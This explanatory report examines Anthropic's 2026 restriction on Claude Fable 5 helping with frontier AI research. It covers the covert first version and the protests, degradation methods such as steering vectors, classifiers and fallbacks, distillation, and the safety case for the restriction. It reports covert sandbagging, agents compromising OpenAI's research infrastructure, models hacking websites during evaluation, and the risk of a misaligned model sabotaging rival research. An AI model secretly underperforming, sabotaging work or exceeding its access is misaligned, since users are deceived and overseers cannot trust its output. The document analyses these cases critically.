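# Restricting AI help with AI research: safety policy or protection from competitors?

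## What does it mean to restrict AI help with AI research?

Restricting AI help with AI research means limiting the use of existing AI models to build new ones. The companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, use them every day to write code, run experiments and fix training systems. They also sell access to these models, so a university laboratory, a start-up or a direct competitor can buy the same help. In June 2026 Anthropic limited that help in Claude Fable 5, a model it had just put on general sale. Anthropic said it did so for safety, because it did not want to speed up other companies whose precautions might be weaker than its own. Critics replied that it was protecting its *lead*, the gap in capability or time between the most advanced developer and the next.

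In this dispute, a *developer* is a company or laboratory that trains *frontier models*, meaning models at or near the highest general capability at the time. A *rival developer* competes with the company imposing the restriction. *AI research* means all the research and development that produces new or better AI models, including the engineering, experiments, training infrastructure and chips. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a similar definition, which excludes the use of AI in other sciences, such as drug discovery.

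### The work of building a model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, and training adjusts them step by step until the model gives good answers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A large training run can occupy a data centre full of specialised chips for months, so researchers do much of their work in smaller experiments, where they test whether an idea is worth the expense of a full run.

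The research group Epoch AI, in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), sorted this work into six phases: deciding what to pursue, designing the experiment, building the code and datasets, running the training, analysing the results and communicating them to colleagues. Models now have some part in all six. They can propose and rank ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on standard tests, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Models also write and debug code, produce training material such as practice problems and simulated environments, and filter and grade data that people would once have had to read. During a run, a model can watch for signs of failure, and afterwards it can plot the results and look for patterns across many runs.

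AI research also includes hardware work, because each type of chip needs its own low-level software before a model will run well on it. In an investor video transcribed by the programmer Willison (2026), Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown described how the company's Mythos model got Claude running on a make of chip that Anthropic had not used before, writing or adapting nearly all of the low-level code.

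Debugging shows the value of such help most plainly. A distributed training run spreads one computation over many machines that must keep exchanging results, so a single bad setting can crash the whole job, and the error often appears far from its cause. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that had begun to crash training jobs in great numbers. An engineer gave Claude little more than access to the machines. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it isolated an obscure debugging flag. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This work required no new idea about intelligence, but training could not proceed normally until it was done.

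AI currently helps more with the engineering in AI research than with deciding what to research. Anthropic distinguishes engineering from research, by which it means choosing and interpreting experiments, and reports that Claude still falls well short of people in judging which goals are worth pursuing. The team behind the open model *ZGCM-1* (2026) judged, by consensus rather than measurement, that AI had worked largely independently in experimentation and monitoring but had only assisted in designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise reports that the company's researchers delegate coding, technical troubleshooting and the monitoring of runs far more than high-level planning. So for now, restricting this help mostly withholds skilled engineering labour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with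 Fable 5, gives only engineering examples of what the model's limit covers: pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for distributed training, and the design of AI chips.

### The feedback loop

AI research differs from other work that models assist because its product is the next model. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern version in two steps. AI systems become better and faster at research, which in effect gives the developer a larger research staff. That staff then produces still better AI systems, which enlarge the staff again. The *speed-up* is how many times faster AI research proceeds with AI help than without it. If the loop works, the speed-up grows with each generation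 of models. Full *recursive self-improvement* is the extreme case, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help.

Older technologies have also contributed to their own improvement, as when engineers use good chips to design better ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues point to two differences with AI. AI can take over a growing share of the tasks involved in making its successor, whereas a chip only powers the designer's tools. Each improvement can also contribute to the next one much sooner, because a developer can use an improved model for research almost at once, while new hardware has to be manufactured first.

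Several constraints affect whether the loop speeds up or fades. Easy discoveries run out, so each further advance takes more effort. Experiments need computing capacity, and training needs data. Some tasks are hard to automate, and a long training run takes months no matter how capable the researchers are. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe the first constraint using a quantity they call the returns to research effort, which they apply to the case where AI does all of the research. If it is below one, discoveries get harder faster than the automated workforce grows, and progress fades. At exactly one, progress continues at a steady pace. Above one, progress accelerates for as long as the quantity stays there and no other constraint interferes. They think the evidence leans towards acceleration, though it rests on limited data and simplified models, and they find the evidence on computing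 capacity mixed.

While people still do part of the work, the parts of the process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, Claude already produces code faster than people can review it, so review has become the bottleneck.

Toner and colleagues describe some observers who are not worried about this loop and regard AI assistance as mundane, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Participants in their workshop with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress towards high automation or an early plateau. New data may not settle the disagreement, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

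The main fear is that progress that would have taken years will arrive in months, leaving people less time to test each model, correct its faults and write rules for its use. Some defences would still take time. Chan, Winter and colleagues observe that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer a vaccine. Safety research may also lag because, according to Chan, Padarath and colleagues, it is harder to measure than capability, particularly if AI systems hide their misbehaviour, and therefore harder to automate. People who hand the research over to AI may also lose the detailed knowledge they would need to catch mistakes in it. And a developer that pulls far ahead in private could gain power that neither competitors nor governments can check. Heads of leading AI companies expressed part of this worry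 in a statement reproduced by Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic. They said that society may need an option to buy time, and that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Those who welcome faster AI research expect its benefits sooner. In *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, the Institute for Progress lists economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases among the benefits a slowdown might delay. OpenAI adds that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, considers defence the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly, since people will need capable AI to protect computer systems against other AI. But Pachocki also calls for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns in the same essay. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison, makes a different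 case for openness. He opposes any slowing of self-improvement. He fears one company having it alone and wants as many people as possible to have it.

### Four acts that go by the same name

In public debate about "restricting" models, people conflate several things a developer can do, which differ in what triggers them and whom they burden.

An *external limit* restricts what customers and other outsiders may use a model for. The relevant limit here is a refusal to help outsiders build frontier models, and it depends on the subject of the request. Developers usually enforce it with a *classifier*, a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and flags those in a restricted category. The developer can refuse a flagged request or use a *fallback*, which passes the request to a less capable model, and can tell the user it has done so. It can also use *hidden degradation*, deliberately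 giving a weaker answer without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic first designed the Fable 5 limit this way, but protests led it to adopt a visible fallback. A *false positive* is a permitted request that the classifier wrongly flags. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how its writer set off a fallback by asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" To spare legitimate users, a developer may offer *trusted access*, which lifts the restriction for people whose identity and purpose it has checked.

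Restricting AI help with AI research is different from blocking distillation, though both may affect the same rivals. *Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the word once had a narrower technical sense, in which one model learns to match the other's full range of probabilities for each answer. Customers who buy access over the internet do not get the data for that, so they train on the text of the answers. Distillation is often legitimate, and developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. They try to stop competitors from harvesting answers in bulk, which they recognise by the pattern of traffic because the requests can be about any subject. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that a request for help with data analysis looks innocent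 until near-copies of it arrive in huge numbers from coordinated accounts. An engineer who asks a model to repair a training pipeline is not distilling, even if the pipeline belongs to a rival, because the engineer wants the repair and does not plan to train on the answer.

A developer can also cut off a company by name, based more on who the customer is than on what any one request contains. Such a ban usually rests on a *competing-use clause*, a contract term forbidding customers to use a model or its outputs to build competing models. Anthropic has relied on such terms against OpenAI and, according to VentureBeat, against Elon Musk's company xAI, whose staff were reaching Claude through the coding tool Cursor. When Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access, it said it would still allow use for benchmarking and safety evaluation, The Decoder reported, but it did not make clear whether OpenAI would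 qualify. A clause alone doesn't stop a customer who is willing to break it. Anthropic said it added a classifier because a classifier acts on a request regardless of who sends it.

An *internal limit* is a restriction that a developer accepts, or is made to accept, on using its own models for its own AI research. It constrains the developer's own researchers, and customers may not notice it. OpenAI came close to an example in the summer of 2026, after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused some training and later confined work with its new Astra model to research environments with higher security. Much of the computing capacity this freed went to experiments on other models, so the limit redirected research at least as much as it reduced it. None of the three acts aimed at outsiders implies an internal limit, because a developer can refuse to help anyone else build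 a frontier model while still using its own best model to build the next one.

### One mechanism, two aims

An external limit, if it works, makes a rival's research slower than it would have been with the help. A person worried about safety values that delay because it leaves more time before another powerful system arrives, perhaps one with poor safeguards. An investor in the restricting company values the same delay because it preserves the company's lead and leaves customers with fewer alternatives. A single classifier that withholds help with training infrastructure provides both benefits, and a more effective classifier provides more of both. A sincere safety team and a sales department with no interest in safety could therefore ask for the same filter, and an outsider who knew only that the filter existed could not tell whether the safety team, the sales department or both had asked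 for it.

Anthropic's own wording puts the safety and competitive aims close together. Its *System Card* expressed concern about "accelerating other AI developers" that might lack comparable safeguards, and the next sentence noted that building competing models with Claude already broke the company's terms of service. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* judged the original version of the restriction to be "far more about maintaining their competitive position", because Anthropic told users when its biology and cybersecurity filters took effect but planned not to tell them about this one. Withholding help would not have supported that judgment by itself.

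Blocking distillation also serves both safety and commercial purposes. Anthropic objects that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that distillation lets competitors quickly and cheaply obtain what others paid to develop. Government restrictions raise the same problem. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who want policymakers to have ways to control the pace of automated AI research, warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except one it favours.

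Developers occasionally rank their motives in public. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought, the written working that the model produces before it answers. Pachocki writes that the main purpose was to keep that working free of pressure to look good, so that researchers could keep using it to monitor the model, and adds in a footnote that preventing distillation was a secondary reason. Users would have seen the same product if preventing distillation had been the main reason.

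## What did Anthropic restrict in Claude Fable 5, and what changed after the protests?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners who defend critical software. Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted by Interconnects, described new safeguards for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. The passage restricting help with AI research was on page 13 of the system card, in Section 1.5. Within two days Anthropic had apologised for the policy and rewritten the passage, but it kept the restriction, which still applies in December 2026 in a visible form.

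### The hidden version

Anthropic wrote in Section 1.5 that it had taken steps to limit Claude's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development" (LLM stands for large language model). Its only examples were pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and the design of ML accelerators (AI chips), and it did not define the category further.

When the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology or distillation were triggered, Fable visibly fell back to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions had no fallback. The limit on AI research instead degraded Fable's performance without a fallback, in a way that would "not be visible to the user". Willison (2026) believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced a silent intervention of this kind.

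Anthropic named three methods it might use to weaken an answer. The simplest, *prompt modification*, changes the text the model receives. A chat service already sends the model other text along with the user's message, such as standing instructions from the company. For a flagged request, the service could add an instruction to keep the answer general, or reword or delete part of the question.

*Steering vectors* change a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes text. Researchers can often find a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a topic or trait, for example by comparing the activations that two contrasting sets of prompts produce. They can then add some amount of that direction during processing. If *h* is the list of activations, *v* the steering vector and *α* the chosen strength, the next layer receives *h*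 + *αv* instead of *h*. A positive *α* pushes the answer towards the trait, and a negative one pushes it away. Steering doesn't change the user's text or the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training.

Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust every weight in a model, which is expensive and produces a whole new copy. *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* freezes the original weights and trains a few extra ones. In a common form called low-rank adaptation, engineers add the product of two much thinner tables to a large table of weights. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a typical addition needs only 65,536. Because the addition is small, a company can store it beside the main model and switch it on only for flagged requests.

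Anthropic gave these methods as examples and did not specify which of them Fable 5 used or how much worse the answers became. It predicted that the measures would have little effect on the model's behaviour outside frontier LLM development. In a passage reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests". That promise was hard to reconcile with the measure's purpose, because a user whose request was flagged would receive an answer that looked like ordinary help but that Anthropic had deliberately made less useful.

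*Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, calls the effect of Fable 5's hidden limit "deliberately triggered sandbagging", or intentional underperformance. Developers publish descriptions of how their models should behave and train the models to match them. The hidden limit operated after training, on each request, so even a model trained exactly to its published description could have behaved differently for some users. Forethought recommends that companies take guarantees about how they run a model as seriously as guarantees about how they train it.

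Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It did not say whether traffic meant requests, conversations or the amount of text. Most customers were very unlikely to be affected, but the few who were could have run into the limit often. If those organisations used Claude about as much as the average customer, the limit would have affected roughly 30% of their traffic, or a smaller share if they were unusually heavy users.

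The website Noqta (2026) gave a higher figure, roughly 0.05% of tasks, but neither version of Section 1.5 contains that number. Noqta's summary makes other mistakes. It counts distillation among the hidden restrictions, although Anthropic had listed it among the visible ones, and it describes "silent fallbacks", although the hidden version did not fall back to another model. The 0.03% estimate is better supported, and it applies only to the hidden version.

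### The protests

Jonathon Ready, a developer who runs a small travel app, wrote about the passage on the day of the release. Ready had trained some of the app's components, including a reranker, a model that puts search results in a better order. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) argued that ordinary software companies now use techniques once confined to AI laboratories, so it is hard to tell where "frontier" work begins. A company that received bad advice while debugging its own model could not tell whether Claude had made a mistake, the problem had no solution, or a hidden limit had taken effect. Anthropic's examples describe much larger projects than Ready's, so the travel app was probably unaffected, but neither Ready nor any other customer could check.

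Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models who writes Interconnects, objected most strongly to the secrecy. Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way, and said an AI that becomes less intelligent without notifying the user is "categorically misaligned". Lambert found the visible cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but accepted Anthropic's right to use them, and asked why there was no classifier that openly downgraded AI research requests in the same way. Anthropic announced almost exactly that change the next day.

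Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" but was more concerned about the reputation of AI safety. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quoted his view that the policy "massively and profoundly raises the status of the argument" that laboratories use safety hype to excuse monopolistic behaviour. Ball's complaint carried some weight because it did not depend on Anthropic's motive. Even if the company had acted entirely for safety, a secret measure that also hurt its competitors would make the safety reasons for its next measure harder to believe.

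Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own effort to build an AI scientist, opposed the restriction itself. In posts that Goldman quoted, Neyshabur imagined Claude refusing to help with AI for cancer research, or becoming "a bit dumb" about the AI part of work on Alzheimer's disease. Those examples went further than Anthropic's text, which named the infrastructure for building frontier models but no medical application. Neyshabur also argued more broadly that concentrating such capabilities in a few hands slows science, an objection that would apply even to a narrow restriction. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

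The critics included safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. According to Goldman, developers had complained earlier in 2026 that quiet changes to Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had made it worse. Some prominent users responded mainly to the model's quality. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the release but considered its safeguards in general "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

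Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had "fully legitimate reasons" to keep others from using Fable or Mythos to develop frontier models. On this view, the reasons would be legitimate even if they were partly or mainly competitive, since a company need not help its rivals. But Mowshowitz called the hidden version of the restriction "a serious mistake". Anthropic's response also treated the decision to restrict help as separate from the decision to hide the restriction.

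### The apology and the new wording

Late on Wednesday 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the limit visible, according to Understanding AI. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Anthropic's developer account on X gave a fuller explanation, which Willison reproduced. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so engineers need time to make it robust, while a hidden safeguard can target requests more narrowly. Anthropic had hidden the limit because it wanted to release Fable 5 quickly with few false positives. It warned that users might now see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

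Anthropic apologized for the secrecy but kept the restricted category. Willison welcomed the new visibility but wanted the company to drop the category. In a note dated 11 June, Lambert praised the quick correction but said it did not fully restore trust.

Under the new system, when the classifier flags a request in Claude's own apps, the request goes to the most recent Opus model (Opus 4.8 at the time), and the user learns which model answered. In the API, which programmers use to connect their own software to Claude, the system blocks the request by default and returns a category label as the reason. The label for this restriction is "frontier_llm". Programmers can then send the request to another model themselves or set up an automatic fallback.

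The fallback model, Opus 4.8, was clearly less capable than Fable 5. Anthropic reported scores of 80% for Fable 5 and 69.2% for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, which tests how well models fix problems in real software projects. On the hardest tasks in FrontierCode, another programming test, the scores were 29.3% and 13.4%. These tests cover general software engineering, so they give only a rough idea of the difference in work on frontier models.

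Anthropic published the revised system card on 11 June, with a changelog. The two versions of Section 1.5 compare as follows.

| | First version, 9 June | Revised version, 11 June |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concern | Speeding up developers that may have weaker safeguards | The same |
| Reason for acting now | Recent models can "accelerate their own development" | Clause removed |
| Examples | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design | The same |
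| Response to a flagged request | Fable 5 gives a less effective answer | An Opus model answers, or the API blocks the request |
| Notice to the user | None | A notice in the apps, a category label in the API |
| Estimated reach | About 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations | No estimate |
| Work outside the limit | "The vast majority of coding work" | "The vast majority of AI development or research" |

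Anthropic may have removed its estimate of the restriction's reach because the number no longer applied. The company had expected the visible classifiers to produce more false positives, so it was probably too low. The current reach is unknown because the revised section gives no new estimate. Anthropic also changed the assurance in the last row. It first promised that most *coding* would be unaffected, and AI research is only a small part of coding. The revised assurance covers most *AI development or research*, which is a stronger claim, but Anthropic softened "will not" to "should not".

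The clause about models that accelerate their own development had fit poorly with the rest of the card. In its risk assessment, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 well below its human engineers and found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress due to AI. A smaller acceleration would be consistent with both the clause and this assessment, but the clause could have led readers to think Anthropic had measured a larger effect than it reported.

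The changelog also records an edit to Section 2.4.3.1 of the card, which considers the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other large AI developers. The first version had a footnote on the alignment of models with the hidden safeguards, and Anthropic deleted the footnote as no longer relevant. From the outside, a model that secretly gives a rival's engineers poor help on its developer's orders would look much like a misaligned model doing the same.

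Users had little time to try the new arrangement. Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped on 12 June after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page that archives the system card. The suspension was separate from the dispute over AI research. Fable 5 was available again by early August, when Anthropic loosened its biology filter.

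### "Competitive use safeguards"

Anthropic used two names for the restriction in the revised card. Section 1.5 describes safeguards for frontier LLM development, but the heading of Section 7.6 refers to the first version of "our competitive use safeguards". Section 7.6 is in the part of the card on model welfare, where Anthropic considers the possibility that its models have experiences that matter morally.

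The hidden version changed Claude's capabilities while the model was running, and Anthropic looked for two possible welfare problems during development, the first of which was distress. Early prototypes made Mythos 5 fail repeatedly in its reasoning, which led to what Anthropic called "apparent distress". Anthropic compared the behaviour to "answer thrashing", a pattern it had documented in the earlier Mythos Preview. It then monitored outward signs of distress and the model's internal activity. By these measures, the model showed no more apparent distress with the launched version than without the safeguards.

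Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them, partly by automated means, to find out whether the limit went against the model's preferences. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic reported resolving the central ones before launch. Mythos 5 preferred the later fallback over the hidden version but still expressed some concerns about it.

These findings show that the prototypes disrupted the model's reasoning badly enough for Anthropic to notice, though they cannot establish whether Claude felt anything. They also show that Anthropic built more than one prototype, monitored the effects and consulted the model before launch. The company had therefore thought through the hidden limit, even if it chose that design because it wanted to release Fable 5 quickly.

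The phrase "competitive use" matters more to the dispute over motives, and Anthropic's current documentation for programmers uses similar language. *Refusals and fallback* defines the "frontier_llm" category as requests that could help develop "competing AI models", which the company's commercial terms restrict. Its definitions of the cybersecurity and biology categories refer to harm. A programmer who looks up why Claude blocked such a request will therefore find a commercial rule, not the safety concern that Anthropic described in the system card.

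This wording does not prove that the motive was commercial. Anthropic's terms had long forbidden customers to build competing models with Claude, and staff writing a filter to enforce that rule could easily have borrowed its language. The company could also have relied on a contract term for legal authority while caring mostly about safety. But the link with competition that critics pointed to does appear in Anthropic's own documents.

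### How the restriction stands now

Anthropic has since applied the restriction to newer models. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks" among the requests that can trigger a fallback from Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. In a comparison on the page dated September 2026, this category is among those with the lowest false positive rates, but Anthropic doesn't give the actual rate.

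Since June, Anthropic has dropped pretraining pipelines from its examples and added kernel development for "certain non-standard chips", while keeping distributed training infrastructure and accelerator design. A kernel is a small program that performs a basic calculation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, efficiently on a particular chip. Anthropic does not explain on the page which chips count as non-standard. Tom Brown's example of Mythos getting Claude to run on a new make of chip involved closely related work. The October version of the page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, already contained the same examples. The list is only illustrative, so the removal of pretraining pipelines does not mean that Fable will now help build them.

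The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, web search results and the model's memory of earlier conversations, so a user can trigger a fallback with material that somebody else wrote. For example, an engineer who asks an innocent question about a folder of code might trigger one because the folder contains a training script.

Flagged requests about frontier LLM development now go to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 has no such restriction, so it can answer with its full ability. The user loses only the difference in capability between Fable and Opus 5. The newer Opus 5.5 does have classifiers for a small set of these tasks, and its flagged requests also go to Opus 5. Anthropic says it matches safeguards to each model's capabilities, which suggests that Opus 5.5 crossed some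 threshold that Opus 5 had not, though the help page does not identify it.

Where people use Claude affects how easily they can see a fallback. In Anthropic's own apps, a notice explains the switch and a label names the model that answered. In the API, the response names the model and normally marks where the model changed. For about an hour after a fallback, however, the API may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model, and those responses name the model but don't mark a switch. People using another company's product built on Claude will learn of the switch only if the product shows it.

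Anthropic gave the restriction less prominence in the next *System Card*, published with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The summary and introduction describe extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity but do not mention frontier LLM development. The table of contents has no counterpart to the old Section 1.5 or Section 7.6. The limit still applied, and both the help page and the programmers' documentation include it.

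Over the same months, Anthropic relaxed its biology safeguards much more openly. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic also runs verification programmes that give qualifying organisations fuller access for life sciences or defensive cybersecurity. Its help pages list no such programme for AI research.

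## What is the safety argument for withholding this help from other developers?

Anthropic's case begins with its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, four months before Fable 5. The report assesses the risks of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or sabotage by a misaligned AI, and rates each one as low or very low. Section 6.1 adds that Anthropic could keep its own models safe and still increase the danger, because its work may help others build powerful models sooner. Those models could pose similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". The Fable 5 system card quotes this passage as the reason for the restriction.

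Section 6.1 describes several ways this could happen. Rivals can distil Anthropic's models, learn from leaked secrets, or study its products to work out how it achieved an improvement. Anthropic's commercial success also attracts investment to the whole industry, and its orders for computing capacity encourage suppliers to build more. The section does not mention the route that the Fable 5 restriction blocks, in which a rival's engineers ask Claude for help. Anthropic knew about that route, since elsewhere in the report it expected some other frontier developers to use Claude Opus 4.6. The August edition added it, according to Mowshowitz's commentary on that edition, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The general worry about acceleration therefore predates Fable 5, but Anthropic applied it to customers' research only when it introduced the restriction.

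To get from this worry to the restriction, the argument needs four premises:

1. Fable 5 gives much more help with building frontier models than the model that answers in its place.
2. Developers cannot get equally good help elsewhere.
3. The developers who lose the help are less careful than Anthropic.
4. Somebody uses the resulting delay to make AI safer.

Withholding help causes little delay if the fallback model is nearly as good or a rival sells an equally good one. Any delay does little for safety if the refused developers are as careful as Anthropic or nobody uses the extra time.

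### How much the fallback withholds

Anthropic's system card reports a test that resembles the restricted work, in which a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. In about 30 trials per model, Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, made training 69.6 times faster on average, compared with 32.6 times for Opus 4.8, the original fallback, and 50.7 times for the older Opus 4.7. A training run that first took 100 minutes would take about 1.4 minutes after Mythos 5's changes, 2 minutes after Opus 4.7's and 3.1 minutes after Opus 4.8's. On this task, a developer limited to an Opus model still gets most of the time savings.

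The gap may be even smaller in practice. Opus 4.8 usually judged its result good enough and stopped after one round of follow-up improvements, although its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. An engineer who told it to keep going might recover some of the difference. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the release, reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The commenter said the work was good enough that they would not have noticed the switch if they had not been notified.

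However, Anthropic's test is small and self-contained, while the restriction covers long projects such as building infrastructure for training across many machines. A modest lead on the test could matter more in these projects, because small differences in reliability can add up over many steps. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%, and nobody corrects their mistakes, the first will complete 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time and the second about 13%. Engineers do correct mistakes, so this example exaggerates the effect.

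Anthropic describes Opus 5, the current fallback, as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 that is still less capable overall than Fable 5. The restriction withholds less each time the fallback improves, unless Fable improves by as much.

In its system card, Anthropic also describes the restriction as protection against sabotage by a misaligned Claude at other frontier developers, where Anthropic is much less able to monitor it. The restriction gives those companies less reason to use Fable 5 for important research. But the fallback passes the same work to another Claude model, Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 comparable on most measures of alignment. The risk of sabotage is therefore a better reason to refuse the work outright than to pass it to Opus.

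### Help from other sources

When Fable 5 came out, Interconnects called it "definitely the smartest model available to the general public", so a developer who lost access to its help could not then buy an equal substitute. By November 2026, however, Epoch AI's benchmark index put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best commercial models by some months, but a developer who runs one on its own machines does not have to send requests through another company's classifier.

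Anthropic's largest rivals need Claude least, because OpenAI and Google can use their own frontier models for research, including unreleased ones. The restriction probably matters more to start-ups, universities and builders of open models, but most of them are further from building a system as dangerous as Anthropic's. The safety argument is strongest for withholding help from a developer that has enough money and computing capacity to approach the frontier but no model as good as Claude. Some Chinese companies may fit that description.

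The restriction could also encourage people to build substitutes. Lambert reported in Interconnects that it had united his peers who build open models in "motivation and concern". Nvidia had released its first flagship open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, the week before. If more companies respond by investing in open alternatives, the restriction will be less effective.

### Whether the refused developers are less careful

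The classifier does not check the safety practices of the company sending a request, so it can refuse a careful laboratory and a reckless one alike. Anthropic replies that its competing-use clause should already deter companies that keep their agreements, so the classifier mainly slows "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

A company that ignores a contract may also ignore safety commitments, but it can break a competing-use clause for purely commercial reasons and still test its models carefully. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the clause in Anthropic's consumer terms could be read to prohibit almost any AI research or development. Breaking a rule that broad is weak evidence that a developer is careless.

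Distillation can lead to missing safeguards more directly than help with AI research does. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that people who copy a model's capabilities may not copy its safety measures. A company that only uses Claude to repair its training pipeline still has to train its own model and choose its own safeguards, so the danger depends on how that company behaves.

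Anthropic has some evidence that it is more careful than other developers, but much of it comes from Anthropic itself. The company reported in its system card that Mythos 5 showed more aligned behaviour than other developers' models. That result compares models in Anthropic's own tests and does not cover security, internal monitoring or how each company decides what to release.

Anthropic's record also includes serious failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the biological-weapons classifiers did not run on traffic from human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. Mowshowitz describes an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, begun after similar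 trouble at OpenAI.

Anthropic disclosed these failures itself, which makes a fair comparison harder, because a company that says less about its mistakes can look safer. Mowshowitz was glad Anthropic had published them and thought the rate of mistakes was no worse than expected. Anthropic has also tightened its controls. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes wider monitoring of AI agents inside the company and new practices for outside organisations that test its unreleased models.

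Anthropic's February risk report concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the substantial acceleration that could come before full automation. The review gives outsiders a reason not to rely on Anthropic's own assessment, but it does not settle which developer is more careful, because METR did not compare Anthropic with others.

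### What happens during the delay

In its February report, Anthropic wrote that "it isn't obvious" whether faster AI development raises or lowers the overall risk. A slower pace would leave more time for safeguards and rules, and would let researchers study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous. On the other hand, faster development might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Advanced AI would also be more likely to arrive while developers still use today's training methods, which Anthropic thinks are less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. And it might arrive before computing hardware becomes so plentiful that progress speeds up even more.

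These considerations are about the pace of AI in general, but the restriction slows only some developers. If Anthropic is in the lead, holding back its customers delays the next company to build a new and dangerous kind of system but not the first, which may be Anthropic itself. That delay could still be valuable if Anthropic used its lead to test the system longer, share what it learned about safety, or wait before building something stronger.

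There is some evidence that Anthropic uses time this way. Lambert estimated that it held back the model behind Fable 5 for more than two months after training. In April it gave an earlier Mythos model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix software flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic also argues in the February report that working at the frontier lets it develop safety practices that others can copy and gives it more credibility with policymakers.

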